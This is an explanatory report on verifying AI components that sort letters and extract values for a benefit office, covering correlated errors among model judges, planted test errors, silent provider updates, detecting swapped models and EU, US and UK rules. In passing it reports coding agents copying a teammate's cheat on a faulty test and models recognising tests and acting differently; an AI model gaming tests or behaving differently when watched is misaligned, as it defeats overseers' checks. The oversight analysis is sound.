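The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. At that correlation, about 40 times as many wrong addresses would get past both models as would if the models made errors independently.

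A program that compares the two readings would still notice if the models made different mistakes, but they often make the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. An address can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, but two models may still both read a smudged 1 as a 7.

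Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models shared more errors too, even after accounting for company and design. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Adding more models helps little. Kohli calculated that nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, using the same reasoning as the design effect for fields in one letter. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths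 problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though the comparison rests on only 17 problems.

In two studies, combining model families did little to reduce missed errors, although choosing a judge from a different company is a common recommendation. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share did not fall. In Habib's study, adding a judge from a second family reduced missed errors from five to four.

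The judge's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different vendor than the extractor. Giving the judge different input may help more. If both models work from converted text, the converter's mistakes affect both every time. A judge that looks at the scan instead doesn't share those mistakes.

Models that can see one another's work may copy its faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of coding agents cheated on a faulty test after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A model used as a judge should therefore not see earlier verdicts.

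### Planting errors to test the checks

Airport security can measure whether its checks work while they are in use. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the image was fake. If not, it records a miss. Managers learn what share of these threats each screener finds. Real bombs are too rare to measure this. Some drug-testing laboratories similarly receive samples with known contents, disguised as ordinary ones.

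An office can use the same method on its reviewers. Each day, software replaces the correct value with a wrong one in 50 of the 12,500 queued items whose answers the office already knows. If reviewers correct 800 of the 1,000 planted errors in 20 working days, their catch rate is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. A day's rereading of approved items gives a much wider range. The planted items take reviewers about 37 minutes a day and may also keep them alert, since errors turn up a little more often.

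Planted letters can test the rest of the pipeline. Planting ten urgent letters a day for 20 working days would estimate recall to within about 5.5 percentage points, if true recall is 80%. The letters should enter as paper in the mail room, because a test that starts at the model would never reveal that the software drops the second page.

The results are informative only if the planted items resemble real ones. When Panda changed figures by a fixed percentage, some ended up with decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all the observable errors in this version, but only 79% after he rounded the figures. Invented letters, such as DWP's synthetic test documents, can also be too easy if they leave out hard cases, such as a rambling letter that mentions hunger only once, on the second page. Old letters with new names and addresses are a better source, provided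 the office removes anything else that could identify the writer.

Neither reviewers nor the supplier should know which items are planted, and the office has to replace the planted items regularly because people remember unusual letters. Models can sometimes recognise a test too, which the next section discusses. The software must also remove every planted item before it has any effect. Otherwise a deliberate error could end up in a real case file, or staff could waste time trying to contact someone who doesn't exist.

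The mix of planted errors matters as much as their number. If 90% of them are misread digits, a high catch rate is almost no evidence that omissions are being caught. The office should plant each kind of error in proportion to how often its random audits find it, and add any new kind the audits find.

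## Is the component now running the one that was tested?

A planted letter tests the version of the component that reads it. If someone changes the component a week later, the office is relying on test results for a version it no longer runs. The office may not know about the change, because it usually rents the model from a provider and controls only part of the pipeline.

| What can change | Who changes it | Example |
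|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider | The same name now leads to a newer model |
| Numerical precision | Provider or hosting company | The host stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory |
| Serving software | Provider or hosting company | A fault sends requests to the wrong servers |
| Instructions, labels and thresholds | Office, contractor or provider | "Debt" becomes "money problems" |
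| Scanner and file converter | Office or mail contractor | A new scanner compresses images more |
| Document mix | Nobody | A rent rise brings in more handwritten letters |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that noticeably affects users but that the provider does not disclose. They point out that rules on AI mostly deal with the model, while many changes happen in the software around it. Ordinary alarms rarely detect such changes. Monitoring that counts failed requests cannot detect them, because the requests still succeed (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026).

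### How Claude got worse under the same name

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of poor answers, although the models' names had not changed. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the first fault sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the output of several models. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a particular chip, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

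The longest of these problems lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025). In the report, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults. It later said that its own evaluations had missed the decline and that its privacy controls had slowed the investigation, in an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

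An office using Sonnet 4 as a hidden component to extract addresses would have had no such complaints to send. Its usual sampling might not have helped either. Suppose the worst hour had lasted all day, and the misdirected requests had returned 5% of addresses wrong instead of 1%:

0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 5% ≈ 1.6%

The letter pipeline would have produced about 410 wrong addresses a day instead of 250. A clerk who checked 80 addresses and accepted the batch if no more than two were wrong would still have accepted it 86% of the time.

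A second case shows that an AI tool can get worse even when its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks about its quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the tool. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

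The instruction had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic had introduced the instruction on the same day as a new model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business systems, rates this combination as the riskiest kind of change. If results get worse, nobody can tell whether the model or the wording is responsible. The paper advises testing each change separately before testing them together.

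### What a model's name guarantees

Providers often offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias, such as "deepseek-chat", points to whatever version the provider currently recommends. A pinned version, often with a date in its name, is supposed to stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that "deepseek-chat" had pointed to a succession of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. An office that tested it at the start and never changed its own software would have ended up running a different component.

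All nine providers in one study offered versioned names, but only five documented how to pin one. Two published a central list showing which version each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. The study relies on public documents and standard access, and one person scored the providers, though a co-author audited the evidence. A large customer may be able to get more information by contract.

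Pinning would not have prevented the faults of August 2025, which affected the servers and the compiler. Providers also eventually retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days. Moving to another host can delay the need to replace a model, but the new host may run it differently. Microsoft's service, for example, adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks.

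### Can a customer detect a swapped model?

A host can also save money by charging for one model and running a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned responses that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats checking which model a service runs as a statistical test. For each request, the named model has a certain probability of producing each possible answer, and the customer has to decide from a limited number of answers whether the service follows the same probabilities. In earlier work, a program trained to recognise models by their style told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish a model from a lower-precision copy of itself, it was right only about half the time, no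 better than chance.

A host can defeat other simple tests too. It can instruct a model to give a false name when asked what it is, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Detection is harder still when the host mixes the models, because most answers then come from the genuine one. In one experiment, a test that compared samples of text did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the lower-precision copy.

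Outputs also differ between honest services running the same model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services with random variation switched off, and no service's outputs exactly matched those the team got by running the same model on its own machines. Hosts use different chips and software, and some add their own instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) found that such instructions alone can cause a text comparison to wrongly flag an honest host for swapping the model. It compares the model's choices of software tools instead, a method that detected the substitution in all 630 pairs tested.

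Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate honest differences from partial swaps. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The customer runs a trusted copy of the named model and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the service:

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σσ*ₜ*²)

Here *sₜ* is the surprise at token *t*, the negative logarithm of its probability. *Hₜ* and σ*ₜ*² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the model's predicted distribution. An answer that the named model could easily have produced should score near zero.

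An honest host may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. That tends to shift the scores of all the answers together. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The researchers set the limit for that count by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings. In one set of tests with short answers, they flagged a service if more than seven of 200 answers scored above 3.

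The table shows how often this test detected a partial swap when the service claimed to be running Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 9% | 33% | 73% |

Increasing the number of requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate for a 10% swap to the previous version from 33% to 62%. Longer answers usually helped too, but with them, one host's copy of that version was detected at most 7% of the time.

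The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that appeared honest. But when the researchers left out the settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions. A positive result is therefore a reason to question the host, not proof of fraud.

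What an office can use depends mainly on its access:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | Many answers from the service and from a trusted copy | Misses many lower-precision copies and partial swaps |
| Counting surprising answers | About 200 answers, the model's files and a graphics processor | Often misses small swaps to a close relative |
| Comparing token probabilities | A trusted copy, and a host that discloses the probabilities | The host can withhold them |
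| Watermarked summaries | A trusted auditor, and the provider's help during setup | Vouches for the summary, not the answer |
| Secure hardware | Special chips, and a host willing to prove what they run | Depends on the host adopting it |

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the watermark. An auditor gives each model a secret list of words, and a small add-on makes the model use them slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later count those words in the summaries. This doesn't work for a model that only returns an address, because it writes no summary.

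Secure hardware offers the strongest evidence. A secure chip runs the model in a sealed area and produces a signed statement of what is running there. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, using such hardware reduced text output per second by less than 3%, though the first word took 16% longer to arrive.

Customers have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, so they can't use the methods that need one. Extracted values are also poor evidence of which model is running, because a short address shows little of a model's style. Knowing whether the model still reads letters correctly matters more to the office than knowing which model it is, since a legitimate update can do more harm than a secret swap.

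### Product substitution and the golden thread

A building contractor may replace a specified product with a cheaper one, or with whatever the merchant has in stock. Marks on the product help an inspector spot the change. Many steel reinforcing bars, for instance, have a rib pattern that identifies the mill. Delivery notes link a batch to its certificate, and as-built drawings record what the contractor put where. But concrete soon covers the marks, a delivery note does not show which wall the batch went into, and an as-built drawing may be little more than a copy of the design.

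Since October 2023, England has required a "golden thread" of information for higher-risk buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require the client to keep this information electronic, accurate and up to date. The procedures for changing it must record who made each change and when, and the client must keep earlier versions of updated documents. The regulations also require the main contractor to log the reason for every change to the approved plans, any advice sought, and how the building will still comply with the rules.

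How much checking a change needs depends on the risk. *Making changes to a higher-risk building project*, government guidance from 2025, treats a change to a tie in most internal walls as notifiable, so the builder must tell the regulator before starting. A change to a tie in an external wall is a major change, so the builder must stop the related work and wait for approval, which can take up to six weeks. Replacing a product with one of the same specification usually needs only an entry in the log.

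An office could grade changes to its pipeline in the same way, but should be careful about what counts as the same specification. Under the building guidance, a product with a different fire rating may be notifiable even if the rating is higher. Likewise, a newer model with better benchmark scores may still misread letters that the old one read correctly. The office should treat a new model, or any change to the urgency threshold, as a major change.

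The golden thread has not yet been shown to work on many finished buildings. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* reports that the first new buildings are approaching the regulator's final approval stage, which will test their owners' record-keeping. The records also depend on honest entries, because if a contractor fits a different tie but logs the specified one, the file will be inaccurate even though nothing is missing from it.

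### Recording what produced each value

The letter pipeline needs a similar file, starting with an inventory of its components. For each one, the office should record the pinned model version, the host, the instructions and thresholds, the file converter, the scanner settings and the date of the last test. It should also ask suppliers which models their software contains. If a supplier will not disclose a detail, such as numerical precision, the office should record it as unknown.

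Every combination of these settings gets a number, and any change creates a new number. The pipeline already links each value to its letter, and it adds this number and the model name the provider returned to that link. At ten characters each, the numbers for 125,000 values a day take up little more than a megabyte.

The office can do better with a model on its own servers, because it can calculate a hash of the model's file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file. It is the closest equivalent to a mark on a steel bar, and the office can check it every morning. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies its models this way. However, checking the hash would not have exposed Anthropic's compiler fault, because the fault was not in the model's file.

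With the log, an office could have found every address that Sonnet 4 extracted in August 2025, roughly 550,000 over 22 working days. But it could not have identified the requests that went to the wrong servers, because none of the nine providers discloses how it routes requests. The office would have had to run all the letters again.

### Running the same letters again

A regression set is a fixed collection of test items that the office reruns to see whether anything has changed. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI systems, suggests a simple measure:

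*D* = share of items for which the old and new versions give different outcomes

*RADE* applies this to types of outcome, such as answering or passing a case to a person. It warns that the measure misses changes in an answer's content, so the office should compare the addresses themselves. A difference isn't always an error, since the new version may have corrected an old mistake.

Suppose the set contains 2,000 old letters with known answers. Models can vary from one run to the next, so the office first runs the unchanged component twice and finds that eight addresses differ. When the routing fault described earlier occurs, about 320 requests go to the wrong servers and roughly 13 more addresses come back wrong. About 21 addresses now differ, which is enough to stand out on most nights, and a clerk needs to read only those letters. A nightly run would add 8% to the pipeline's use of the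 model. The office should spread the requests over the working day, because a fault may affect some hours far more than others.

Each risk needs its own limit. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried 25 programming tasks on seven Claude models. Results on database and login tasks were stable across models, but results on tasks that required a fixed output format varied more. A single average could have hidden this difference. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent change, but ordinary variation could also explain it, since some identical requests passed in one run and failed in another. They say they chose their limits by intuition.

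Chishti and colleagues propose blocking any update that fails a test. That works with a pinned version, because the office decides when to move to the next one. With an alias, the update is already running by the time the test fails, and the office can only hold the results or switch to a backup. The contract should explicitly allow such tests, because six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

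A fixed test set cannot detect a change in the incoming post, because its letters never change. The office also needs to test a sample of recent letters, as *RADE* recommends. If results on the fixed set get worse, something in the pipeline has probably changed. If they hold steady while results on the recent sample get worse, a change in the letters is the more likely cause. The scanner may also be at fault. Tests on stored images bypass it, so the office should keep some paper letters and rescan them from time to time.

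Recent models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that, according to Anthropic in November 2026, its new Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than its other recent models did, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Test letters drawn from live post reduce the problem because they have the same smudges and digressions as the other letters. But an old date, or a replaced name that clashes with the rest of the letter, can still reveal the test, and a model may notice without mentioning it.

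## What does the law require of components that only sort and extract?

So far the office has chosen its own checks. Whether the law requires any of them depends mostly on what happens to the pipeline's output afterwards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but it also contains an exemption that closely fits mail rooms. A model that only sorts documents or extracts values from them can avoid nearly all the Act's duties.

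### What the EU asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others almost unregulated. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety parts of products such as lifts, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The Annex III entry relevant to a benefit office covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

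The provider, who develops the system or has it developed, must manage its risks, test it, document how it works, build in logs and human oversight, state its accuracy in the instructions, and monitor it in use. The deployer, who uses the system, has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. An office that builds its own pipeline is both provider and deployer. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

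Even a high-risk system may never undergo an outside inspection. Providers of systems on the Annex III list, other than biometric systems, check and declare their own compliance. The technical standards that would help them are late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. It covers the provider's quality management procedures, not how accurately a model reads addresses, for example.

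### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a system whose purpose is on the list is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give examples of each.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
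| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing eligibility checks after officials have completed them |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a case handler references to the relevant law |

Sorting and extraction count as narrow procedural tasks and sometimes as preparatory tasks. The Act's preamble lists three procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data (extraction), classifying incoming documents (sorting) and detecting duplicates. The reasoning is that such tasks do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

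The Commission reads the exemption narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. In one of its examples, a system that handles visa files can scan documents, convert them to text, put them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates, and still remain exempt. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents by merit, hides any of them, suggests next steps or labels material "useful" or "less useful". A busy official will probably start with the documents labelled "useful" and may never open the others, so the label can affect the decision even though the official makes it.

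A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as health, economic situation or reliability. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but predicting from a letter that its writer is likely to fall into debt would be.

A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting one system into small components. Suppose one model extracts a claimant's income, another scores the claim and a third writes a summary for the official. The extractor alone only structures data. Under the draft, however, authorities would assess the three models together if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and the extractor would lose its exemption. A procedural component keeps the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence how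 someone examines a case.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list either, because listing depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer does not change. At most, the reviewer's role can help show that the model's task is procedural or preparatory.

If a supplier markets a document reader for every kind of document and excludes high-risk uses only in the terms of service, the European Commission would still treat the product as high-risk when such uses are foreseeable. If an office uses a product to assess benefit claims when it was sold for ordinary filing, the office may take on the provider's duties.

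### Who decides that a system is exempt

The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Before releasing the system, it must document what the system is for, why that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, which exemption condition it relies on and why, and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The assessment needs no prior approval, but a market surveillance authority can ask for it at any time, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Commission encourages buyers to look up a supplier's exemption in the database.

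The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, since the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. The Commission's deadline for the guidelines was 2 February 2026, and its consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act*. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by late November.

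### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules for the purposes listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the delay was due to missing standards and to countries that had not yet set up their authorities. The duties to document and register an exemption are in the postponed part of the Act, so they will not apply until December 2027 either.

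The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use before that date until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, but an insurer could run an unchanged pipeline indefinitely. This gives owners a reason to put off improvements, because replacing a model that keeps misreading handwriting might count as a significant change and bring the system under the rules.

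The Commission proposed dropping mandatory registration for exempt systems in November 2025, but negotiators restored it in their deal the following May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. They also shortened the form. A provider must still give the system's purpose and the condition it relies on for the exemption, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Anyone who consults the register will therefore learn that a provider considers its letter sorter "a narrow procedural task", but not why. A charity that suspects a mistake cannot demand the full assessment, though authorities still can.

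### Three versions of the letter pipeline

If a benefit office in an EU country puts the letter pipeline into service after December 2027, how the law treats the pipeline depends on which of three jobs it does.

**Filing letters by type.** The easiest case is a pipeline that sends changes of address to one team and medical evidence to another. Under the draft, a system that only identifies who should assess a benefit application is not on the Annex III list, so its provider would have nothing to document or register. If an authority saw sorting applications as part of evaluating them, the exemption for classifying documents should still apply, and the provider would write its assessment and register the system. Either way, the Act would not require anyone to measure how many letters the pipeline misfiles.

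Extracting a new address for the mailing list is equally safe, but in a housing benefit scheme that sets rent limits by area, the address helps determine how much a tenant receives. The Commission counts the level of a benefit as part of eligibility. An office therefore has to trace each extracted value to its last use before it can classify the model that produced it.

The exemption is almost certainly unavailable to a model that ranks letters by urgency, because ranking is more than a narrow procedural task. If the model also infers from a letter that the writer is ill or has no money for food, it is evaluating the writer's health or economic situation, which is profiling. The pipeline can avoid the high-risk rules only if its purpose is not on the high-risk list.

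That depends on what the letters are. If they are applications for income support, and the pipeline judges eligibility and orders the queue accordingly, the draft classes it as high-risk because the order affects when people get their money. It is less clear whether ranking by urgency alone is high-risk, but two other passages suggest that it is. The Commission includes people being wrongly placed in a "less prioritised category" among the harms the rules address. It also excludes from the high-risk list tools that find people in need of preventive care, but only if nobody uses the results to set priorities or otherwise influence access.

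General post is harder to classify. A plea for help in a letter about a change of address is not an application, and flagging it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. A separate entry covers emergency calls, but a letter is unlikely to count as one. DWP's letter scanner would be a difficult case if the UK were in the EU. A provider could reasonably argue that the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to the scanner, even though missing 25 urgent letters a day could do more harm than misreading 250 addresses.

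Suppose a benefit claimant writes that she has savings of €1,600, the model extracts €16,000, and the next program refuses her claim because its limit is €10,000. The rule on split systems should make the whole pipeline high-risk, because the extractor's output decides the case. This holds even though the extractor only turns unstructured data into structured data, which the preamble gives as an example of a harmless task.

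The rule may leave a loophole because it refers to several AI systems working together, and a program that compares savings with a fixed limit is probably ordinary software, not AI. A provider might argue that the pipeline contains one exempt AI system and one program outside the Act. This argument looks weak because the draft also denies the exemption to tasks that materially influence the outcome, but a single example in the final guidelines could remove the doubt.

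The position changes if a person examines the evidence. The Commission's draft would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Hidden components cannot qualify for the exemption under that condition. The exemption also relies heavily on review, because the draft does not make it depend on how many errors case handlers catch.

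### Does the exemption spare the right systems?

The case for the exemption is that most document sorting is harmless. Without it, a supplier whose model tells application forms from supporting letters would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a monitoring plan. The money for these might do more good if spent on systems that decide claims. Heavy duties could also push offices towards worse tools. The Act applies to AI, so an office could avoid it by using a crude keyword rule of the sort that may have missorted ICE's recruits. AI Law Wiki reports that CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE, which represent technology companies, called the deal on the July amendment a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, while the consumer organisation BEUC complained that it weakened key protections.

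The argument against the exemption is that it depends on what a component is supposed to do, while silent errors occur when it does something else. An extractor that turns €1,600 into €16,000 has a great deal of influence on a decision, even though a working one only passes on what the claimant wrote. The Commission accepts that some risks may remain in exempt systems, but a system that meets one of the conditions for exemption faces no further test of how risky it is. The high-risk rules then do not require its provider to state its accuracy, keep logs or monitor errors, although these measures are the most likely to reveal a fault that raises no alarm.

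The Commission suggests, as one example, that a system that flags incomplete forms so the office can return them to applicants could be exempt. Suppose such a system handles 2,000 complete claims a day and wrongly flags 1% of them because a converter dropped the last page. Twenty people a day would have their claims returned and wait longer for money, and in the office's figures their claims would look like forms that applicants had filled in badly.

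The rule on split systems answers much of this objection where extracted values lead to a decision about eligibility. It does little about two swapped digits in a bank account number, which can send a payment to a stranger without affecting anyone's eligibility. Data protection law helps somewhat because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, but someone has to notice the error before asking for a correction. Fines under the AI Act would not repay the claimant, and compensation claims follow other rules.

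The burden argument is convincing against the full set of duties but much weaker against a duty to measure accuracy. A clerk can compare 300 randomly chosen letters with the extracted values in about five hours. Requiring exempt providers or their customers to publish the result once a year would cost little, and readers would learn more about a letter sorter from it than from the summary of reasons that the negotiators deleted from the form.

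### Federal agencies in America and public records in Britain

The US government's rules for its own agencies also depend on how a system is used, but set a higher threshold. Under a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such uses. They must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

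The American test, "a principal basis", is harder to meet than the EU's "materially influence". An urgency flag would probably not qualify, because it affects when a caseworker opens a letter but the caseworker then decides on other grounds. A pipeline that extracts the savings figure that leads to a claim being refused probably would. The American rules are already in force, while the European ones are a year away. But the American rules bind only federal agencies, and a later administration can withdraw them with another memorandum. Brookings looked for the required information on high-impact uses and found that compliance was patchy at the start.

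Britain relies mainly on public disclosure. Since 2024, government policy has required departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. No statute imposes this duty, and a department can comply even if the tool is poor or the entry is uninformative. Departments can also publish late, as DWP did with its letter scanner.

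The records are still valuable because they let outsiders ask questions about a tool, whereas the American practices are meant to make the agency ask those questions itself.

The three versions of the letter pipeline would probably fare as follows:

| Pipeline | EU, from December 2027 | US federal agency | UK government department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files letters by type | Not on the list, or exempt and registered | Entry in the agency's inventory | No record |
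| Ranks letters by urgency | High-risk for benefit applications, doubtful for general post | Entry in the agency's inventory | Public record |
| Feeds a benefit decision | High-risk | High-impact | Public record |

### Why the technology matters for American banks

Banks, which receive complaints, loan documents and proofs of income in bulk, have long had guidance on checking the models they use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised banks to have people independent of the developers validate their models. The validators were to check whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance covered both models a bank had bought and those it had built. Many of the checks in earlier sections, from independent release to sampling against ground truth, would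 fit easily into this validation process.

The model-risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI. A bank that sorts complaints with a simple statistical model, like the one DWP uses for journal messages, can use the guidance to validate it. If the bank replaces that model with a large language model that sorts the same letters into the same categories, the guidance no longer applies, even though the job and the harm from a misfiled complaint are unchanged. The EU's test avoids this oddity because it depends on what a system is for.

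The omission has a reasonable defence, though a weaker one for extraction than for a chatbot that gives open-ended advice. Guidance written for models that produce numerical estimates may suit generative AI badly, and detailed advice on such a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date. Banks also remain under a general duty to operate safely, whatever software they use. But someone can check an extracted income figure by opening the scan, whereas validating a credit model may mean waiting years to learn which borrowers repaid their loans.

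## Who pays when a hidden error surfaces years later?

Some errors will get past every check, and liability law determines who bears the loss. It may also prevent errors, because a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. Builders have long faced claims over latent defects, which are faults that reasonable inspection at handover would not have found, such as a short wall tie behind finished brickwork.

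### Ten years of liability in France

A French builder is liable for serious defects for ten years after the owner accepts the building. According to the legal directory Global Law Experts, the owner has to show that the damage weakens the structure or makes the building unfit for its purpose, but does not have to show that the builder was careless. *The Ten-Year Rule*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, adds that a builder cannot contract out of this liability and that every later buyer can rely on it.

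A claim against a bankrupt builder is worth little, so French law requires the builder to insure its own liability and the owner to take out a separate policy before work starts. Under the insurance code, which French Business Law reproduces, the owner's insurer pays for the repairs before anyone has established who was to blame, and can try to recover the money afterwards.

Insurers in ten-year schemes often insist on technical inspections because they may have to pay for a cracked wall in year eight and would rather have the foundations checked before the concrete is poured. The insurance can cost up to 1.5% of the structure's value, including inspections.

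The French rule covers only damage of a certain seriousness, and Serin (2018) warns that a claim often requires long and costly legal action. The ten-year period can also be too short. The wall at Oxgangs stood for about a decade before it fell.

### Longer deadlines in England and Wales

Owners in England could once lose the right to sue before they knew anything was wrong, because the time limit for negligence claims started when the damage occurred, even if nobody had noticed it. As 39 Essex Chambers' *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* explains, Parliament passed the Latent Damage Act in 1986 to soften this rule. The Act gives claimants three years from when they could reasonably have known of the damage, up to a final limit of 15 years.

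The Building Safety Act 2022 went further for homes. The Defective Premises Act 1972 requires anyone who builds a home to make it fit to live in, and owners used to have six years to sue under it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Civil legal action for residential building defects* (2023) puts the new limit at 15 years, and the UK Supreme Court's *URS Corporation Ltd (Appellant) v BDW Trading Ltd (Respondent)* puts it at 30 years for claims that had already arisen when the change took effect in June 2022.

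For homes that are already standing, the 30-year limit can only change who pays for defects, not how well the homes were built. The 15-year limit could make builders more careful, but many building companies won't exist in 15 years. When no solvent company is left to sue, taxpayers may have to pay. Designing Buildings' *Building defects at national scale and government interventions* lists public grants for Irish houses made with defective concrete blocks and several programmes for dangerous cladding in the UK.

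### Does an insurer's inspector improve the building?

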